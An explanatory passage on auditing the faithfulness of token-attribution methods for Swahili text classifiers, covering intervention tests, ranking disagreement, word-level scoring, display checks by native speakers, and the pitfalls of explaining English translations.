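Using two interventions, such as deletion and replacement, shows whether a result depends on how the test changes the text. In support of this, Basu and Chakraborty report four texts where gradients chose "a" over the sentiment words, and both interventions gave a win rate of 0%. Their positive examples are less convincing, because the main evidence that those attributions were faithful is their high win rates.

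Rankings of attribution methods are more likely to disagree for some models than others. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) ranked attribution methods on English film reviews using seven ways of replacing tokens. The rankings agreed well for a classifier trained on the task, but for a general instruction-following model they agreed only when another model wrote natural replacements. Using this remedy in Swahili requires a model that writes good Swahili. Even then, comparing interventions can't reveal an error they share, such as deleting and replacing the same word fragments.

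Scoring whole words avoids splitting credit between a word's pieces, but it can't fix a method whose scores don't depend on the model. It also hides cues in prefixes and endings, so an auditor looking for those should keep the piece scores too.

Native speakers can check whether the software displays the words correctly. They should type out the labels they see on the finished chart, so that the auditor can compare them with the stored text. This catches reversed letters, broken words and missing characters. It can't show whether the scores are faithful to the model, and neither can asking speakers if the highlights make sense, because a map can look sensible without reflecting what the model does. Adebayo and colleagues found that some attribution maps look strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in an image without using any model.

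### Explaining an English translation instead

If a system classified a Swahili text, explaining an English translation of it doesn't explain that decision, because the explanation covers how a model classifies the English text. Translating therefore doesn't remove the need for these checks, even though researchers have tested the methods most thoroughly in English.

Suppose a classifier has learned to flag Swahili posts containing *xaxa*, an informal spelling of *sasa* ("now"). Both spellings become "now" in English, so attribution on the translation cannot reveal that the classifier relied on the spelling. Even a perfectly faithful method would explain only the decision on the English text, which may differ from the decision on the Swahili original, as mBERT's results on Swahili translations showed.

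Checking that the labels match removes the obvious failures, but the same label can have different causes. To measure the remaining problem, an auditor can plant a cue by training the classifier to rely on informal spellings, then translate the test texts and count how often the cue survives.

Another shortcut is to ask a generative model to read Swahili and explain its prediction in English. This keeps the original input, but Banerjee and colleagues found that the language of the explanation can change how strongly predictions depend on the cited words.

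If the reader doesn't know Swahili, it is safer to compute the scores on the original text and print an English translation under each word. The reader then sees which Swahili words received the scores.
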